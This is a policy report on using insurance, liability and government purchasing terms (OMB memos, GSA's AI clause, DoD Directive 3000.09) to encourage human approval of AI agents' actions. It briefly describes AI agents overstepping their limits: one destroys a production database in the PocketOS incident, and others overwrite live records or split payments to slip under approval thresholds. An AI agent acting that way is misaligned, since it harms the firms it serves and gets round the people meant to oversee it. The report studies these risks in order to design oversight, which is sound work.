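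The discount doesn't have to be exact. Checking the riskiest payments justifies a 48% lower premium, but a 5.4% discount would cover the cost of the check. The insurer needs to know, however, that clerks are actually reviewing the payments. If they approve payments without reading them and the firm still gets the full discount, the insurer collects $364,000 and can expect to pay out $500,000, so it has a financial reason to audit the clerks' reviews.

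A deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays, gives the firm a reason to prevent losses even if the insurer can't see what the firm does. Suppose every harmful payment in the invented example costs exactly $10,000. Checking the riskiest 5% of payments stops 24 harmful ones a year, so with a $2,000 deductible the firm spends $37,500 on checks and saves $48,000 in deductibles. The checks would save the firm money with any deductible above about $1,560.

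That deductible would do little to prevent a single mistaken payment of $5 million. A limit caps what the insurer will pay and leaves the firm responsible for the rest, but this has no effect on a firm that couldn't pay the rest anyway. An exclusion can target one behavior, such as making transfers above $50,000 that nobody approved. Insurers can also require a precaution as a condition of cover, as some cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login).

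### Pricing an agent from its logs

Insurers have hardly any past claims from which to calculate a discount for AI agents. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose using an agent's trace, the log of its actions, instead. Their unit of insurance is an episode, which combines one customer, one task and one trace with the assets at stake and the terms of the policy. They don't price a model by itself because the same model can be harmless in a test environment and very costly in a live business.

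Each action receives a score for irreversibility: 0 for reading a file, 0.9 for a completed financial transaction, and 1 for a permanent deletion. The method multiplies this by a weighted sum of four other scores, which cover how much the action could affect, how uncertain its outcome is, how early in the task it comes, and how clearly the log would tie a loss to the agent. An agent that only reads files scores zero. A formula turns the scores into a probability of failure, and the customer's assets and policy terms turn that into an expected claim. The premium is then:

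P = (1 + θ) × E[L] + λ × CVaR₉₅(L)

E[L] is the expected claim and θ is a basic loading. CVaR₉₅(L) is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and λ sets how much the insurer charges for the capital to cover them.

In one worked example, an agent repairs a program and uses it to update a company's live database. After eight steps, most of them reading files, the estimated chance of failure is about 6%. It jumps to 23% at the ninth step, when the agent overwrites live records without a trial run. An alert set at 15% would interrupt the agent only at that step. With $29,200 at stake, the expected claim is $6,453 and the premium is $12,324.

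That premium looks too low. Xu and colleagues use $18,327 as the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. But if there is a 22% chance of a loss, and those losses average $29,200, the worst 5% of cases must average at least $29,200. Correcting this would raise the premium to at least $15,600.

They tested the method on 25,000 simulated episodes. A flat premium, the same for every customer, differed from the true expected loss by an average of $17,700, while premiums based on traces differed by $569. The flat premium overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000–20,000 per episode and undercharged some financial customers by up to $55,000. In a further simulation, low-risk customers left and the flat premium rose toward the cost of insuring the riskiest customers.

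The fall to $569 depends entirely on simulated data, and the simulation favors the method. It gave each episode a hidden probability of failure, generated the agent's actions from that probability with some random noise, and used the same probability to calculate the true loss, so the traces were bound to be informative about the loss. On 5,000 real traces from coding agents, the risk score was a weak guide to failure. Given a failed task and a successful one, it would rate the failed one as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

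Xu and colleagues also used 1,000 real coding traces, but assigned dollar losses by rule because no claims existed. They simulated intervening whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost of review. This cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to about $3,100, while interrupting 18.8% of episodes. Intervening whenever an agent used a dangerous type of tool interrupted 25.7% of episodes and left that average at about $5,000.

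The share of loss that a review prevents was another assumption, so the 72% is not evidence that human reviewers catch mistakes. An expert accepted 295 of 300 risk labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are sensible, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't confirm the dollar amounts.

More accurate premiums alone did not change the extreme losses, because the simulated customers didn't react to the price. A real firm might add review to lower its premium, as in the payment example.

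### Why a narrow role is easier to insure

Xu and colleagues argue that an insurer can reliably price an agent from its traces only if the agent has a defined role, with a fixed type of task and limited permissions. Their theorem estimates how many past episodes an insurer needs before pricing from traces is sure to beat a flat premium. That number grows with how many features of the agent's behavior the insurer has to track, and it rises steeply with the largest possible loss. Restricting the agent's tools limits how many features there are to track, and a payment cap limits the largest loss. A general-purpose agent has no fixed list of things it might do, so it is unclear whether any amount of past data would be enough.

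The theorem compares two ways of setting a premium and doesn't prove that a general agent is uninsurable. Insurers can still use rough indicators, such as a firm's size and industry. But they will probably charge a higher loading when they are less sure of the risk, which would make bounded agents cheaper to insure even before insurers have enough claims data to calculate a precise discount.

### When insurers make an industry safer

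Trout examines when insurance reduces harm compared with liability alone, despite moral hazard. Insurance can help most when firms take too little care, perhaps because they couldn't pay a large claim, are racing competitors, or underestimate rare disasters. Insurers must also have a good reason to make these firms more careful.

Insurers make more effort with a few large policyholders, because inspecting thousands of small ones costs too much. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get far more attention. For small losses, an insurer can charge an approximate premium and wait for claims to come in. A catastrophe could bankrupt it, so it has to study the risk first. Specialist insurers, especially mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders, tend to do this better than general insurers.

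The liability rule also affects how insurers reduce claims. Under negligence, an insurer can do so by helping a firm win in court. Trout cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers helped firms hire lawyers who buried damaging information. Strict liability leaves less to argue about in court, so preventing harm becomes a better way to reduce claims.

Insurance has a mixed record of reducing harm. In one US study that Trout cites, drivers who chose to let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer, but Cohen and Dehejia found that compulsory car insurance increased road deaths. Pollution insurance seems to reduce catastrophic accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but has sometimes made small, frequent pollution worse.

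This is discouraging for the payment example, where the losses are small and frequent and the firm would be one of many customers. Trout expects little benefit from a broad mandate that covers many developers and deployers with limits of around $100 million. Trout instead recommends requiring only the few developers at the frontier to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks. They would be barred from using captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because these would do little to correct the developer's own judgment. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that didn't fund the research but could gain from a mandate.

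Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can tell which AI developers are safer. Trout replies that even a rough premium, based on the scale of a developer's operations and the industries it serves, would discourage it from deploying too widely. That answers the concern about how much risky activity a firm does. But a premium based only on size and industry would be the same whether or not the developer added an approval step, so it would do little to encourage bounded designs.

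### What insurers are excluding

Many business insurance policies don't mention AI, so they may cover AI losses by default. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this "silent AI" coverage with the "silent cyber" coverage of twenty years ago, when insurers discovered that ordinary policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. Insurers responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber policies.

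In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. It drafts the standard forms on which most US general liability policies are based. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three:

- **CG 40 47** removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel.
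- **CG 40 48** removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- **CG 35 08** removes bodily injury and property damage from separate policies for products and completed work.

Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Jergler that insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use these forms, probably as a step toward adopting them.

The exclusions don't favor bounded AI. As Lyons explains, CG 40 47 applies to harm "arising out of" any machine-learning system that can create content, including text and code. That includes both an agent acting alone and a chatbot whose every sentence an employee checks, so a firm doesn't regain cover by adding human approval. In the longer run, though, the exclusions could help, because an insurer that sells AI cover separately has to price it and can then charge less for a system with limits.

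Existing policies may already leave some losses caused by AI agents uncovered. In the PocketOS incident of 2026, which Xu and colleagues cite, an AI agent destroyed a production database in nine seconds. General liability policies usually don't treat electronic data as property, so they probably wouldn't pay for such a loss even without an AI exclusion. Cyber policies are mainly designed for breaches and outages, so they may not cover data deleted by an agent using access its owner gave it. A firm facing this risk would need a policy that explicitly covers mistakes by its own software agents. It might also need separate cover for restoring its data and for its customers' claims.

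No insurer appears to have published a discount for human approval of an AI agent's actions. The closest sign is a warning from the insurance broker Lockton that autonomous transactions could change how insurers assess and price policies as human safeguards become less effective (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*). A surcharge for autonomy would give firms the same incentive as a discount for approval. For now, the $336,000 saving in the payment example is an estimate of what a well-informed insurer should offer, and firms cannot count on getting it.

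### When many claims come at once

Insurance works best when policyholders' losses are unrelated, so that few of them have a bad year at the same time. Losses from AI agents may be related, because so many agents run on the same few models. One faulty update could cause the same mistake at thousands of firms on the same day.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms like the invented one, none of which reviews its payments. It collects $700 million a year and expects to pay out $500 million. Suppose also that each firm's agent has a 1% chance each year of malfunctioning and causing $5 million of harm instead of the usual $500,000. If the malfunctions are unrelated, about ten firms have one each year, and the insurer can easily pay the extra $45 million.

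If all the firms use the same model and malfunction together, the average extra cost is still $45 million a year. But in a year when that happens, claims reach $5 billion, and the insurer needs another $4.3 billion to pay them. If investors want 8% a year for keeping that money available, the insurer has to pay them $344 million a year, or $344,000 per firm. Keeping capital available for a disaster that may never happen therefore adds far more to the premium than the expected claims do.

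The simulations by Xu and colleagues show the same tension. With a modest charge for extreme losses, premiums covered claims and administrative costs in 23.8% of trials. A larger charge raised this to 79.8%, but reduced the share of episodes worth insuring from 78.7% to 51.5% if nobody intervened. Intervening in the riskiest episodes raised that share to 67.5%. Expensive capital can therefore make limits on an agent more valuable, if they still work when the shared model fails. A bank's payment cap would still limit losses in that case, and so might a clerk who notices that something is wrong.

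### When nobody will sell the cover

Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few might sell frontier developers a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for about 6–10% of the limit each year. A $300 million policy would cost $18–30 million a year. By comparison, typical cyber insurance premiums are 0.05–0.5% of the limit. Trout expects that nobody would sell a policy with a limit much above $500 million.

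Requiring developers to carry insurance that nobody sells would amount to a ban, because no developer could comply and keep operating. Trout suggests encouraging developers to form a mutual insurer, and threatening to create a joint underwriting association if they don't. The association would force existing insurers to share the risk, probably at a higher premium. Governments intervened in this way when affordable terrorism cover disappeared after the September 11, 2001 attacks.

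A mandate can also fail if it requires only "liability insurance", because a firm might comply with a policy that excludes nearly everything its agent could do wrong. The law should list the losses a policy must cover and the exclusions it may not contain. It should also specify what happens to firms whose insurer withdraws partway through the year.

### The nuclear precedent

In the 1950s, nuclear power companies couldn't buy insurance against a major accident either. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which combines compulsory private insurance, a pool funded by the whole industry, and a cap on liability. The table gives the amounts from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025) and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

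| Source of money | Amount for one accident |
|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $500 million |
| Payments from the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion |
| 5% surcharge on those payments | Up to about $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million |
| **Cap on the industry's liability** | **About $16.3 billion** |

If claims exceed the cap, Congress decides whether to provide more money. After a severe release of radiation, owners must give up most of their legal defenses, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. All other US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so this system is the main source of compensation.

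The private layer is cheap, with an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor, or 0.22% of the limit. Claims have been low. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million, and no accident has reached the second layer. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants, and adjusts each premium based on what it finds. An AI insurer would need similar access to a developer's systems before it could reward limits on autonomy.

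Owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, so the industry doesn't have to keep $15 billion in reserve. This also gives every owner a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. However, owners owe the same amount for each reactor whether it is well run or not. Payments can't exceed $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full sum could take almost seven years.

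Critics call the cap a subsidy because the industry doesn't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. Liability for a similar US accident would be capped at $47.8 billion, so the industry would pay for little more than half the damage. Trout thinks a high cap does little harm to safety, since a firm facing losses that large will already be doing most of what it can to prevent them. This argument is less convincing for firms deciding whether to build a more dangerous system at all, because the cap makes the activity look cheaper than it is.

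A similar pool for AI would suit a few developers better than thousands of deployers. Five developers would each have to pledge $3 billion to match the $15 billion nuclear pool. To favor bounded designs, the law could base each developer's share on how much its customers use agents without human authorization, instead of charging all developers equally.

Price-Anderson exempts reactors under 100 megawatts from paying into the second layer, a distinction based on size rather than safety. A plant with six 77-megawatt reactors, as in one NuScale design, would therefore owe nothing to that layer, even though all six sit in the same pool of water. A single reactor with the same total output would owe up to $165.9 million. An AI law that exempted agents with low spending limits would have the same weakness unless it added up the limits of all the agents a firm runs.

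## Writing human authorization into government purchasing

A government can refuse to buy AI systems that act without a person's approval. It doesn't have to wait for courts or insurers to make autonomy more expensive. This refusal enters the break-even condition through M, the profit a firm would lose without approval.

Governments can require human authorization through use rules, which govern how an agency's staff may use AI, and through contract terms, which specify what the vendor must supply. Suppose an agency buys the invented payment agent. A use rule might require a clerk to approve every payment above $50,000. A contract term might require the vendor to build the agent so that it can't send such a payment until a clerk approves it. If clerks ignore the use rule, the agency can discipline them, but the vendor has done nothing wrong. The vendor has broken its contract, and may lose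 the business, if the contract includes that term and the agent pays without approval.

Neither the use rule nor the contract term works well alone. With only the use rule, the vendor may not have built a way for the clerks to stop a payment. With only the contract term, the agent waits for a clerk to click, but nobody has told the clerks to read anything first.

### The US budget office's memos

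The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how US federal agencies operate, issued two memos on AI in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it.

M-25-21 has stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, train their operators, and ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability" suitable for the use. That wording doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so an agency could comply by having staff monitor a system and step in when something looks wrong.

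An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these safeguards for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, and must report the waiver to OMB. Small pilot projects can also be exempt, and the memo doesn't cover national security systems.

The hypothetical agent would probably not count as high-impact if it only paid an agency's suppliers, but an agent that decided which families receive benefits probably would.

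M-25-22 turns some of these duties into contract terms by directing agencies to negotiate rights over their data, guard against dependence on one vendor, and get what they need from vendors to carry out M-25-21's safeguards. It doesn't require every AI contract to include human authorization, so an agency that wants an approval step has to ask for one.

Both memos appear to remain in use. GSA's March 2026 draft of a federal contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), refers to both. In August, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' association, still quoted M-25-22 as government policy in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). OMB published further guidance for AI contractors in December 2025, but it concerns ideological bias rather than human approval.

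### Canada's human final decision

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closer to requiring authorization. Federal departments fill in a questionnaire to assign each system an impact level from I to IV. At Levels I and II, where the effects are small or moderate and usually reversible, the system may decide alone. At Levels III and IV, where the effects are serious and hard to reverse, the directive as issued in 2019 states that "the final decision must be made by a human".

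The directive governs how departments use systems, but it also affects contracts. When a department licenses a system from a vendor, the government must keep the right to access and test it, including its proprietary parts, when needed for an audit or investigation. A vendor that wants to keep its software closed to inspection can't easily sell to a department that follows the directive.

The directive covers administrative decisions, which affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Refusing a permit is one, but paying an office supplier's bill may not be. An official who accepts every recommendation from the system still formally makes the final decision.

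### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The 2023 version requires the department to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This requirement concerns the weapon's design, so the department has to pass it on to the companies that build the weapon. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. "Appropriate" can mean that a person approves every target for one weapon, while for another, such as a missile defense, a person switches it on and it then fires by itself. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

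A flexible standard like this lets the department set different limits for different weapons. It also gives a vendor little assurance about how the department will use its product, since the department decides what is appropriate and can rewrite the directive.

### The Anthropic–Defense Department dispute

In early 2026 the Defense Department used its buying power against a vendor's limits on autonomy. Anthropic was supplying its Claude models under a 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms barred using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. The department wanted the right to use the models for all lawful purposes and gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree.

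Anthropic refused. It argued that current AI models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which would endanger soldiers and civilians, and that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values. It didn't object to partly autonomous weapons, and it offered to work with the department on research to make fully autonomous ones more reliable.

The department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. In its view, the law and its own policies already dealt with both, and a private company should not be able to decide which lawful military operations go ahead. A commander can't easily renegotiate a software license during an operation.

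The two sides therefore disagreed less about what the department should do at the time than about who could change the limits later. The department's argument has merit because voters can't remove a company's executives. But Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate" judgment, so Anthropic's term would have guaranteed something the department's own policy did not.

On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Defense Department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which bars defense contractors from using its products in their work for the department. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department the same night. According to OpenAI, the department may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires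 human control. OpenAI also said that the contract refers to those laws and policies as they stood at the time, so later changes wouldn't loosen the limit.

Anthropic sued in two courts in March. On March 26 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the president's order and the designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public statements. On April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law. After these two rulings, Anthropic was shut out of Defense Department contracts but could work with other agencies. Both rulings were interim, so later decisions may have changed this.

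A government can use its buying power to discourage AI systems that act alone by refusing to buy them, but it can also refuse to buy from a firm that insists on human control. The threat of losing sales for that reason weakens a vendor's incentive to build limits into its products, especially if its rivals will accept broader terms.

### The March draft of the GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use to buy goods and services. On March 6, one week after the president's order, it published a draft AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive attempt so far to define what federal contractors owe the government when they use AI.

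The draft's paragraph on human oversight required the contractor to give the government a means of "human oversight, intervention, and traceability". A system that reasoned in steps or acted as an agent also had to summarize its steps, explain which model it had chosen and why, and show where it had found its information.

A vendor could comply by supplying a stop button and a readable log. The agency could then require approval of each payment, but the paragraph did not oblige it to. The log could still help an unpaid supplier prove its claim.

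Another paragraph of the draft, however, could have made it harder for vendors to require human approval. It required the contractor to license its system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing to produce data outputs because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The draft defined data outputs to include any "action produced by the AI System". Suppose a vendor's policy barred its agent from paying more than $50,000 without a clerk's approval. If an agency told the agent to pay $60,000 without asking anyone, the agent's refusal could have put the vendor in breach of contract.

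The outcome would have depended on whether the limit counted as a discretionary policy or as part of how the product worked. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* objects that the term was unclear and that the ban could override safety guardrails that developers build in during training. The draft did say that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, which would protect a refusal learned in training but perhaps not a software setting such as a payment limit.

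Under the draft, an agency and a vendor could agree to change the license paragraph for a particular order, but not the oversight paragraph. An agency could therefore have accepted the vendor's $50,000 limit. The draft left the decision about how much autonomy to allow almost entirely to the buyer.

### From the June revision to the final clause

GSA published a much narrower version on June 17. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that this version applied only when a large language model (LLM) processed government data. It exempted LLMs embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors, and those "incidental" to what the agency was buying.

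The June draft also limited the government's license to the purposes of each contract and to the features the vendor sold commercially. These limits were better for bounded designs, because a vendor whose ordinary product required human approval to act had a stronger argument that it could sell the government the same product.

The duty to disclose intermediate steps remained. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement complained that most contractors use someone else's model and can't force its developer to reveal those steps. This is a fair objection to a duty to explain a model's reasoning, but a weaker one to a requirement for human authorization. A contractor that connects a model to a payment system can hold a payment until a person approves it, without the developer's help.

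The final version took effect on October 19, 2026. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that applies before formal rulemaking. Under the memo that set up this process, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), each contracting officer decides whether to add new terms to contracts already awarded. An AI agent that an agency bought last year may therefore stay under its old terms.

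The final clause is broader than the June draft in the kinds of product it covers. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists chatbots, agentic systems and LLM-enabled document tools among the covered products, if the LLM is a material feature and handles government data. The clause doesn't apply when a contractor uses an LLM only in its own internal systems.

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the main changes in the final text but does not mention human oversight, so it is unclear whether GSA kept, reworded or dropped the oversight duty. Even if the March wording survived unchanged, the vendor would only have to make oversight possible, so an agency that needs an approval step should write one into its own order rather than rely on the clause.

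Other parts of the final clause could support human authorization indirectly. As Will reports, a contractor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens safety guardrails or behavioral constraints. An update that switched off an agent's approval prompts would arguably qualify, and the agency could switch them back on or stop using the product. The government can also suspend use of an LLM at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed performance problems. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that contractors must provide technical capability where compliance depends on how an agency configures the LLM.

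An agency could use the power to suspend against an AI agent that ignores its limits or against a vendor that won't remove them. GSA also cut most of the wording about "unbiased AI principles", but Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, says in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that what remains leaves an official some room to "force the hand of a vendor". Anex-Ries was discussing political pressure over a model's answers, but officials could apply the same kind of pressure to a vendor's limits on autonomy.

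### What an approval term would cost

In the invented payment example, genuine review costs $0.75 per payment. Suppose 200,000 of the firm's million payments are for a government agency and carry the same risks as the rest. The firm runs the payment service, so its own staff would review the payments. It still pays for 10% of the harm it causes.

| Contract term (all figures invented) | Payments reviewed | Review cost | Harm prevented | Price increase the firm needs |
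|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every payment | 200,000 | $150,000 | $60,000 | $144,000 |
| Approve the riskiest 5% | 10,000 | $7,500 | $48,000 | $2,700 |

The price increase is the cost of review minus the firm's 10% share of the harm that review prevents. If the agency won't pay more, the firm will accept the term only when its expected profit from the contract exceeds that amount.

Requiring human approval of every payment would add 72 cents to the price of each one, while requiring it for only the riskiest 5% would add less than 1.4 cents per payment on average. As with the firm's own reviews, requiring approval of every action is wasteful when most actions carry little risk. But reviewing every decision could easily be worth it for a system that makes a few hundred decisions a year about who loses a benefit.

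If the agency's own clerks gave the approvals, the vendor wouldn't need to charge more, but the agency would need about 3,300 hours of staff time a year. A use rule can therefore look free in a procurement budget while costing as much as a contract term. Agencies short of staff will be tempted to approve quickly or look for ways to avoid the rule.

### How approval terms lose force

Waivers do the most damage when they cover the riskiest actions. Suppose the agency requires approval of all 200,000 payments but waives it for urgent ones, which are the riskiest 5%. The waiver saves $7,500 in review costs but gives up $48,000 of the $60,000 in prevented harm. The remaining reviews cost $142,500 and prevent $12,000 of harm. Urgent payments may well be riskier than average, since fraudsters often demand quick payment. M-25-21's requirement to report waivers to OMB helps, but a waiver that expires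 after a few months would give an agency more reason to fix the underlying problem.

A narrow definition can leave out the action that needs approval. If only payments above $50,000 need approval, an agent could pay a $120,000 bill in three payments of $40,000 without it, so the contract should add up related payments. Under M-25-21, an agency might describe an AI system's output as only one factor in a decision and conclude that the system isn't high-impact.

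The GSA clause has a similar problem because, since the June draft, it has applied to LLMs rather than to AI systems in general. An LLM might read a bill while a separate program pays it. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asked GSA to limit the clause to data sent directly to the model, excluding processing by other components before or after. That limit might be reasonable in a rule about protecting data, but a rule about human authorization would then fail to cover the payment.

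Exemptions for embedded AI matter more as ordinary software gains agents. GSA's March draft took its definition of an AI system from a US law that excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors and map navigation. The June draft kept a similar exemption. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wanted to widen it to all commercial products, including business software with built-in AI assistants. An accounting package that started paying bills by itself could then have been exempt from the clause because the agency had bought it as accounting software.

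In the final version, GSA did the opposite and expressly covered document and productivity tools. A better exemption from human authorization would depend on what the software can do. A word processor that suggests sentences could stay exempt, while one that can send money or delete records would need human approval for those actions.

An approval term achieves little if nobody checks that the approval is real. Suppose the agency in the invented contract pays the extra $144,000 for review of every payment, but the firm's clerks spend three seconds clicking "approve" on each payment instead of a minute reading it. This costs the firm $7,500 a year instead of $150,000. The firm pays another $6,000 in damages for the errors its clerks miss, so it gains $136,500 by cheating. If the agency had a one in four chance of finding out, it would need a penalty of at least $546,000 to remove that gain.

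The final GSA clause lets the government run automated assessments of an LLM for bias, truthfulness and safety. Those assessments test only the model, so they wouldn't reveal the clerk's three-second approvals. The agency would need a contractual right to see approval times and rejection rates, and to test the reviewers with deliberately wrong payments. It should have its own clerks tested too, preferably by an inspector from outside the office that benefits from faster payments.

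## Estimating whether purchasing terms change commercial products

A government contract that requires human authorization directly affects only the systems the government buys. In the invented payment example, the agency accounts for 200,000 of the firm's million payments, so its approval term does not cover the other 800,000. The term has a much larger effect if vendors then make the same change for private customers, which economists call a spillover.

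### When government demand spreads

A vendor is more likely to change its product for everyone if the government buys a large share of it, or if keeping two versions is expensive. Suppose a developer adds an approval step to its payment agent for one government agency. If maintaining a separate government version would cost $200,000 a year, and giving every customer the approval step would lose $50,000 a year in sales, the developer will sell one version with the step. But if it can add a setting that turns the step on only for the agency, at a cost of $5,000, it will leave the step off for everyone else.

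A government order can also pay for a supplier to learn a new skill, which the supplier can then sell to others. And it can settle which of several standards to use. Buyers and suppliers may each be waiting for the other to commit to a standard, and a large public order can end the wait.

Spillovers can also be harmful. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) points out that if a purchasing rule sets a sharp threshold, suppliers that would have exceeded it by more may do just enough to clear it. A vendor that had planned to require approval of payments over $10,000 might raise that limit to $50,000 to match the government's.

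### Green buildings in California

Simcoe and Toffel tested for spillovers from city policies that required new public buildings to be green. Most of the policies specified LEED, a certification program run by the nonprofit US Green Building Council. The policies did not apply to private developers, so any increase in private LEED buildings would be a spillover.

Simcoe and Toffel had data on 735 California cities from 2001 to 2008. They matched 26 cities that adopted a policy with 180 that didn't but had similar populations and similar shares of Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of how much residents cared about the environment. For each year a policy had been in force, private developers in cities with a policy registered 2.1 more buildings for LEED certification than those in the matched cities. Simcoe and Toffel call this a 30% increase, but that figure compares one year's extra registrations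 with an average total of 7.4 over all eight years.

By the same calculation, registrations also rose 12% in neighboring cities without a policy of their own. This makes it less likely that the result came from local officials giving green projects faster permits. However, when Simcoe and Toffel compared cities before and after adoption, the increase was statistically significant only in the neighboring cities. With just 26 adopting cities, the study could easily miss a real effect, but the evidence is weaker than a reader might assume from the 30% figure.

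The best explanation seems to be that the policies gave architects and contractors a reason to learn the standard. The number who passed the LEED exam rose by about 22% in adopting cities, although this estimate is less certain. Simcoe and Toffel found no larger effect in greener cities, which would have suggested that the policies worked mainly through publicity, or in small cities, which would have suggested that they worked by making existing suppliers cheaper. They also found that more trained professionals led to more private registrations, and vice versa.

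Conditions were favorable because governments paid for 26% of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, LEED was new, and owners of certified buildings could charge 3–5% more rent. Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their results where the government buys little or the standard is already mature. They also didn't measure whether the extra certified buildings used less energy.

### The airbag order

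In 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) canceled a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Airbag suppliers were already running out of contracts. Two years later, NHTSA and the General Services Administration asked for bids on 5,000 compact cars with driver-side airbags. Ford supplied them as 1985 Tempos. No other carmaker bid, according to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who had lobbied for the order.

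The government's order of 5,000 cars was small. GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984) put the extra cost at about $1,050 per car, or $5.3 million in total. The order equaled only 1.4% of the 350,000 Tempos and Topazes (a sister model) that an insurers' research group expected Ford to sell in 1986, so the government's share of sales can't explain much of what followed.

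Supplier learning is a better explanation. Albaum (2005), a former insurance executive who favored airbags, reports in the history *Safety Sells* that Ford was still paying for a mothballed pilot plant. The order gave Ford a reason to design an airbag for an ordinary family car. Albaum concludes that federal contracts like this one kept a small airbag industry in business. The cars also supplied a safety record. In *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989*, Roberts (1989) counted 167 crashes in which airbags inflated in these and other government cars, with no severe injuries.

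Private buyers didn't follow at first. In a speech at the handover, the transportation secretary said she hoped private fleets would (Dole 1985, *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars*). Ford offered the airbag as an option on 1986 models, and the insurers' group expected about 17,500 sales that year. By February 1987 Ford had sold 749. It then temporarily cut the price from $815 to $295.

By the 1990 model year, 27% of new cars had driver airbags. Nader credits the order with starting the competition that led Chrysler and others to adopt them, but regulation had also changed. A 1984 government rule phased in automatic protection from the 1987 model year and gave carmakers extra credit for choosing airbags over automatic belts. The rule probably explains most of the increase. The order may have helped by making sure at least one large American carmaker was ready to choose airbags when the rule took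 effect.

### Encryption and accessibility

Government standards for software are used more widely than the tests that go with them. FIPS 140 sets security requirements for the parts of a product that encrypt data. US agencies must buy products that a laboratory has tested against it, while private customers can ignore it. *Organizational Views of NIST Cryptographic Standards and Testing and Validation Programs* (Haney, Theofanos and colleagues, 2018) draws on interviews with staff at 21 organizations that develop products using encryption. Six of them built and tested their products to the standard without getting them certified.

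Cost was the most common complaint about certification, raised in 12 of the 21 interviews. One company supported so many browsers and operating systems that it calculated certification would cost over $100,000 per release, and it decided not to sell to the government at all. Seven organizations said that certification could discourage updates, since changing a certified product may invalidate its certificate. One participant described security fixes waiting six months to two years for this reason. The interviewers came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the program, and didn't choose organizations at random, so the interviews show how a standard can spread without its tests but not how often that happens.

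NIST (2011) reported that 61% of the encryption modules that vendors brought in for voluntary testing had security flaws, which the vendors corrected during the process. A firm that adopts the standard but skips laboratory testing may leave such flaws in its products.

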